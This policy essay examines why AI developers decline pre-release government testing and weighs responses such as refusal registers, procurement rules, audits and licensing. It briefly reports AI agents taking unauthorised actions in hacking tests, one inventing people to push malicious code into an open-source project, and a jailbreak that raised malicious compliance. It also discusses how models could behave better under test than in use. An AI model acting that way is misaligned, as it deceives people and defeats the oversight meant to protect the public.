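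Wang and colleagues blame much of the poor record on the commitments, which the White House wrote vaguely and without a way to check whether companies kept them. They recommend precise commitments tailored to different kinds of company, and regular public reports on what each company has done.

### Why developers decline

Pressure from a developer's home government is the best-documented reason for withholding a model. A senior American official explained the September request, and a British official confirmed that it was made. Anthropic has not said publicly why it withheld Mythos 5.1, so the connection to that request is an inference, though a strong one.

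Developers worry about delay, but there is no public case of one refusing a test because of it. The White House reportedly cut the review period in the June order from 90 days to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If a developer replaces a model after four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that time, and a 90-day review would take up three-quarters. The actual delay should be shorter, because the government wants versions that are almost ready and can review them while the developer runs its own final checks. Axios' sources said that the framework also limits employees' access to a model during the review, so a developer that uses its unreleased models for research might have to slow that work.

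Companies' lawyers take the risk to trade secrets seriously, but their advice doesn't show that any company has stayed out of testing because of it. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the confidentiality and intellectual property terms before they opt in to the American framework. It also warns that if companies share information about software flaws through the government's planned clearinghouse, that information could come out in later lawsuits.

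The American framework excludes open-weight models, and Nolan found that some companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit one. Even if a certification scheme admitted these models, their developers might stay out because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, which would make a certificate like Tarn 2's nearly meaningless. This explanation for staying out is an inference.

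Being based abroad probably matters too, often for the same companies. Ropes & Gray predicts that submitting a model to an American intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a foreign developer's own country. This seems plausible for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese companies whose open-weight models, according to Nolan, worry Washington most. Beijing seems very unlikely to let any of them give the NSA an unreleased model.

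The idea that cost keeps small firms away is also an inference, and the available evidence points slightly the other way, since the small developers in Nolan's report were unhappy about being left out. That might change with a £325,000 evaluation fee, which would be trivial for OpenAI but a serious expense for a start-up with a few dozen staff.

A certifier should worry most about developers that decline because they expect to fail, and this is the hardest reason to document. Mythos 5.1 shows why. Anthropic had an obvious reason to avoid a repeat of what AISI had reported weeks before the model's release, which was that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented people to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

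Other evidence makes that explanation less likely, and pressure from Anthropic's home government fits the facts better. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, so the company could have expected a better result than last time. Anthropic also published those figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two unauthorised actions, yet OpenAI gave AISI its next flagship model.

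That conclusion applies only to one well-known company whose decision journalists investigated for weeks. A less prominent developer that expected its model to fail would have no reason to admit it, and could cite trade secrets or delay instead.

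## What a government can do when a developer declines

Suppose every developer joins a certification scheme except Dunmore, an imaginary rival of Calder's. Dunmore's models account for 10% of all use but carry five times as much risk per use as the others. If the other models carry one unit of risk for each 1% of use, they contribute 90 units and Dunmore's contribute 50, which is 36% of the total of 140. If certification halved the participants' risk to 45 units, the total would fall to 95, a drop of 32% rather than 50%, and Dunmore would account for more than half of the remaining risk.

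If Dunmore joined and halved its risk too, the total would fall to 70. If it declined, customers might dislike the certified models' stricter safeguards and move to Dunmore. If its share of use doubled to 20%, the participants would contribute 40 units and Dunmore 100, and the total would be 140 again.

The case for doing something about Dunmore depends mostly on the assumption that its models are five times as risky as other developers' models, and that figure is invented. If its models were no riskier than anyone else's, a scheme without Dunmore would still cut total risk by 45%. Nobody has measured this ratio for real developers, so a government should use its first responses partly to measure it.

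The table lists the main responses from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Response | Legal power needed | Whom it reaches | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish who declined | Usually none, unless a confidentiality agreement forbids it | Developers whose customers care | Agree to a test, then give late or limited access |
| Test released models without consent | None to buy access, but perhaps an exemption from the terms of service | Any model the public can use or download | Sell only to chosen customers, or recognise the testers |
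| Buy only certified models | Existing purchasing powers | Developers that want public contracts | Sell to private customers only |
| Require insurance | New law | Developers with sales or assets in the country | Buy a cheap policy full of exclusions |
| Compel audits | New law | Usually companies above a certain size | Write weak rules and follow them |
| Compel access for testing | New law in most countries | Developers that sell in the country | Stall, or withhold the product |
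| License release | New law | Developers that sell in the country | Release abroad, or use the model only in-house |

### Publicity, and tests that need no permission

The British government sometimes names a model it is testing when the news is good. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A public register would be as open about refusals. For each frontier model on sale, it would show whether AISI had asked for access and whether the developer gave it before release, gave it late or refused. "Not asked" would need its own entry so that a buyer such as a hospital didn't mistake it for a refusal. The register should also print the developer's reason, because Anthropic's entry for Mythos 5.1 would otherwise have left out the US government's probable part in the decision.

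AISI could lose some goodwill by publishing a register, because developers that now cooperate only partly might resent having that made public. AISI has little goodwill to lose with Dunmore, which has already declined.

The evaluator could also test Dunmore's models anyway, as governments do with cars. The US government has crash-tested new cars since the late 1970s and buys them from dealers, so a carmaker can't decline. When the European programme, Euro NCAP, published its first results in 1997, the small Rover 100 did so badly that sales collapsed, and Rover dropped it within a year. Ratings of AI models for weapons risks would probably affect sales less, because those risks fall mainly on people other than the buyer.

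CAISI has already tested models without needing the developer's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that makes its weights public. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But CAISI has been instructed to examine foreign rivals, and buyers might reasonably suspect bias until it publishes the same tests on American models whose developers have declined certification.

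This approach is most informative for open-weight models, because the evaluator can strip out the safeguards and train the model further, just as an attacker would. These are also the models for which a certificate means least. With a closed model, testers get only the public version, so they can measure how long its safeguards last but may learn much less about its underlying abilities. In both cases the test comes after release, when the developer of a closed model can still fix it but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

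Dunmore might try to interfere with the testing. Many developers' terms of service forbid getting round safeguards, so Dunmore could close the evaluator's account. A short law could make such terms unenforceable against a state evaluator. Dunmore could also give the evaluator a better-behaved model than its customers get. Volkswagen did something similar with about 11 million diesel cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. University researchers helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road. The evaluator should likewise use ordinary accounts, change them often, and compare its results with what real customers report.

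### Buying and insuring only certified models

American federal agencies must use certified modules to encrypt sensitive information, which helps explain why companies have tolerated such long queues for certificates. A similar rule for AI would make certification worth more to developers. Suppose Dunmore's figures match Calder's, except that Dunmore also earns £30 million in profit from public contracts that require a certificate. The value of passing rises from £20 million to £50 million, and the minimum chance of passing that justifies applying falls from 64% to 40%. A developer with a 30% chance would still not apply.

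The rule would have to cover both the model and products built on it. Otherwise Dunmore could avoid the rule by supplying a software company that sells to the government. The government should also phase it in. If a health service required certificates while only one developer had them, that developer would have a monopoly. The service could begin by giving certified suppliers extra points, then require certificates once three or four suppliers qualified.

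Extending the rule to water companies or power stations would require more legal power, because the government would be restricting other organisations' purchases. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that British ministers were considering a similar restriction, which would ban essential services from buying from risky vendors. That proposal concerned cyber security in general, and treating every uncertified model as risky would greatly widen its scope.

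If insurance were compulsory, Dunmore would have to satisfy an underwriter instead of a state evaluator. The underwriter might demand a test, but it might ask very little in order to win Dunmore's business, as cyber insurers did with their customers. The required amount is also hard to set. A law requiring £1 billion of cover, far more than specialist AI insurers sell, could shut most developers out of the market unless the government sold the cover itself. A much lower requirement would do little about catastrophes, so compulsory cover is better suited to leaked files and break-ins than to weapons. Compulsory cover would also be pointless where a legislature had shielded developers from the relevant lawsuits.

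### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 7 July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes its terms. The audit requirement covers companies that develop a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they qualify, whichever is later.

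Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get unredacted documents, though the company may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

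Even a $3 million fine is only 0.6% of the revenue at which the duty begins, so a company that disliked audits could treat it as a cost of business. Being sued by the attorney general might do more damage.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the company writes itself. The law lists what the framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the thresholds. Dunmore could choose lenient ones, meet them, and pass without the auditor testing a model. If Dunmore gave its weights away and earned less than $500 million, it would avoid the audit altogether, however many people used its models.

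Developers can't use the voluntary federal reviews under Executive Order 14409 in place of the Illinois rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a company may follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's. Congress could still override the state law.

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, asked Illinois legislators in May to drop the bill's audit requirement. It argued that there are no recognised standards for auditing a frontier model's safety, no body that certifies the auditors, and no agreed method, so companies would face fines for failing to do the impossible. It also criticised the bill's language as vague, asking whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as a reasonable risk, or only 0.01%. NetChoice suggested that Illinois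 first commission a study of whether the necessary standards and auditors could exist, and require audits only once they did.

The complaint about timing is fair. California has until 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audits begin, to set criteria for approving independent verifiers. But the work is more feasible than NetChoice claimed. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about risk, and an auditor checking whether Dunmore ran the tests it promised before the release date needs access to records more than a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with experience of SOC 2 or cyber security audits could build the missing expertise by 2028. If governments wait for the profession to mature before creating demand for it, it may never mature, because few firms will train auditors whom nobody has to hire.

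NetChoice's objection to "unreasonable" risk is stronger, because an auditor can't measure whether a risk is unreasonable. The first audits should stick to questions of fact, such as whether the company ran the tests, recorded the results and acted on them.

### Who can demand a model

The European Union can already demand access to models for testing. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company complies with the Act, if the company's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market or the public at large. It can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its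 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million, roughly 100 times the highest penalty in Illinois. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge them. They do not create a general test before release. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, and Dunmore could launch its model before the AI Office acts. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. This is mildly encouraging, though reporting an incident is a much smaller concession than handing over a model.

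Britain has been moving towards similar powers but has not decided how far to go. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling in early October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October, Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with AI-related hacking and loss of control.

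The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and punish those that didn't comply. If an energy company used Tarn 2, Calder could count as a critical supplier and fall within the law.

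Smith objects that ministers introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine them. The objection is reasonable, and it is stronger because later regulations will determine which of the two readings is right. Even on the broad reading, Dunmore could block the route through essential services by forbidding energy and water companies to use its models and selling to everyone else.

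The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee evidently did not think the amendment had solved the problem. A month after the government tabled it, the committee's list of ten gaps still included the lack of legal powers over model access and the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also noted that most leading developers are American or Chinese, which puts them largely beyond Britain's reach.

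In the United States, forcing a developer to give the government access to a model would probably take an act of Congress. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a law that would let the president do it alone. They considered the Defense Production Act the most plausible candidate, since President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require testing. But they argue that Congress meant the law's information-gathering power for finding weak points in supply chains, and that making a company hand over a model doesn't fit that purpose.

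Ball and Frazier instead recommend a voluntary test of two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that a model was unusually good at hacking, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. They think developers would agree because they would fear the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate", and because cooperation might prevent a compulsory scheme.

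The proposal has the great advantage of needing no new law, and the White House adopted something like it a month later. But both of its incentives are weaker than they look. The press cannot report who declined if the government keeps the participants secret, as it does now, and the threat of a compulsory scheme works only if Congress seems likely to pass one. A public register of participants and a credible bill would make the voluntary scheme work better, so even a government that prefers to keep it voluntary has a reason to prepare a compulsory one.

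The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argues in *Safety first?* (2024) that Britain should go straight to legal powers. It says AISI should be able to block releases and to demand models, training data and documents as a condition of selling in a market of nearly 70 million people. The institute compares AI with medicine, where drug companies don't set the standard for their own trials and a regulator can refuse to approve a drug. It concludes that testing means little without the power to withhold approval.

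That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic has changed its safeguards in response to findings from testers who had no power over it. The institute argues more convincingly that a developer that controls access can submit one version for testing and sell another, and that a legal right to examine the product on sale would make this much riskier. It also estimates that established safety regulators typically need more than £100 million a year, compared with about £60 million for AISI, so it expects that industry may have to pay a levy.

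A duty to submit models can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the evaluator can finish 15 in time. The other five would reach the market untested, and Dunmore could make a missed deadline more likely by submitting its model in a busy month.

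### Amodei's proposal and the power to stop a release

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, asked for stronger powers than any of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

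The testing principle is the most relevant to Dunmore. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that it would require government agencies, or private bodies they license, to test every frontier model for biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, and could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally. No other response in the table deals well with a model that its developer never sells. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

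Amodei has long believed in voluntary pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Certification could spread the same way, even if customers ignored it. But Amodei now thinks voluntary pressure is not enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. The Dunmore example illustrates this with numbers.

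David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big labs with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

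Sacks is right that a flat fee hurts small firms more. The illustrative £325,000 fee is about $430,000, which is less than 0.1% of $500 million in revenue but almost 9% of $5 million. A threshold that exempts smaller firms can solve most of this problem. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal in June would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The research spending test is useful because it would cover a rich laboratory with little revenue, which Illinois's law would miss. Custom models need a separate rule because many are retrained copies of larger ones, and the law would have to specify when the customer becomes responsible.

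Every threshold leaves something out, however. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and alter. If Dunmore were small, the exemption that answers Sacks's objection would cover it too. Anthropic could also gain commercially from rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. That is a reason to let somebody else set the threshold, but it doesn't make the argument about defection wrong.

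Under a licence, a developer must pass tests before it can sell its model, whereas a government with only the power to stop a release must show that the model is dangerous to block its sale. Current tests suit the power to stop releases better than a licence, because they are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety.

Under licensing, a false alarm also keeps a safe model off the market. The earlier test failed 80% of unsafe models and wrongly failed 10% of safe ones. If only ten of 1,000 models were unsafe, a licensing body using that test would block eight unsafe models and 99 safe ones, or about 12 safe models for each unsafe one. That might be worth it if each unsafe model could cause a catastrophe, but it would be hard to defend for lesser harms. A government using a power to stop could reduce such errors by having a second team reproduce the finding and letting the developer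 challenge it before a tribunal.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, which leaves room for measures milder than a ban. Large fines would deter a company with money to lose, though perhaps not one close to bankruptcy. None of this is likely to become federal law soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation even after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

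### Whether developers would keep their products away

A country that makes testing compulsory might lose access to the models. Smith stresses this risk for Britain, which depends on American and Chinese developers. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of 68 cases.

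So the fear has some basis, but most of the delays came from data protection law, especially its effect on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Britain had fewer delays than the EU even though its data protection rules are broadly similar, probably because European regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. This suggests that a compulsory test with clear rules and a fixed deadline would drive away fewer products than a vague one.

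Britain never had to wait for whichever model ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, although developers there could build on it immediately. Smith cites the 7% figure as a sign that regulation is already delaying British access, but in the first five months of 2026 companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be the bigger obstacle.

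The study can't settle the question, because neither market required a government test before release during those years, and the AI Act's rules for these models weren't yet enforceable. It also covers only four large American companies. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, far more than the average, so even similar companies can respond differently to the same law.

By a rough estimate, applying costs Calder £2 million per model, including lost sales, or £6 million a year for three models. A company that makes £60 million a year in Britain would probably pay that and stay, but one that makes £1 million would probably leave unless the government waived the fee and tested quickly. Countries could also accept one another's tests, so that a developer paid once to sell in several markets. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants Britain to align its requirements with American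 and European ones, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is taking evidence on a global AI safety convention during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Some departures would be welcome. If Dunmore left because it expected to fail, and its customers moved to certified models, total risk in the opening example would fall from 95 units to 50, lower than if Dunmore had stayed and halved its risk. The benefit would be smaller if attackers could still reach Dunmore's models from abroad, and would largely disappear if Dunmore published the weights.

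### What to try first, and when to compel

A government could take these steps in order. The numbers in them are judgements, and a legislature might well choose others.

1. **Use the powers that need no new law.** The evaluator publishes a register of requests and refusals, and tests every widely used frontier model whose developer has declined. Public buyers give extra points to certified models. After a year or so, the government should have a first estimate of how much worse the decliners' models are.

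2. **Pass a reserve power to demand access.** Eighteen months separate the signing of Illinois's law from its first audits, and a developer that replaces its model every four months would release four versions in that time. A government that waits for bad evidence before it starts legislating will be too late. The law should say in advance what triggers the power, and the evaluator's head should apply it, not a minister.

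3. **Require narrow audits of the largest developers.** These don't need to wait for a refusal, because they check promises that the companies have already made. They should cover facts until auditors have standards for anything harder.

4. **Order access when a developer's record justifies it.** One trigger would be two refusals in a row without a good reason. Another would be a test without consent in which the safeguards lasted less than half the time the standard requires, so under ten hours for a certificate like Tarn 2's. A serious incident involving an untested model should be enough by itself. If the developer's home government is behind the refusal, ministers should negotiate with that government first, as Britain did in October.

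5. **Stop a release when testers can show the danger.** A second team should have to reproduce the finding. For open-weight models, the order for access must come before release, since withdrawing the model afterwards achieves very little.

6. **License releases only if those powers repeatedly come too late.** The evidence would be several cases in which an access order or a stop order arrived after the harm, together with tests accurate enough that the government wouldn't block a dozen safe models for each dangerous one.

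The reserve power should also expire after perhaps three years unless the legislature renews it. If by then models from developers that declined had done about as well in the tests as the certified ones, Dunmore's refusal would matter little, and the government could leave it alone.
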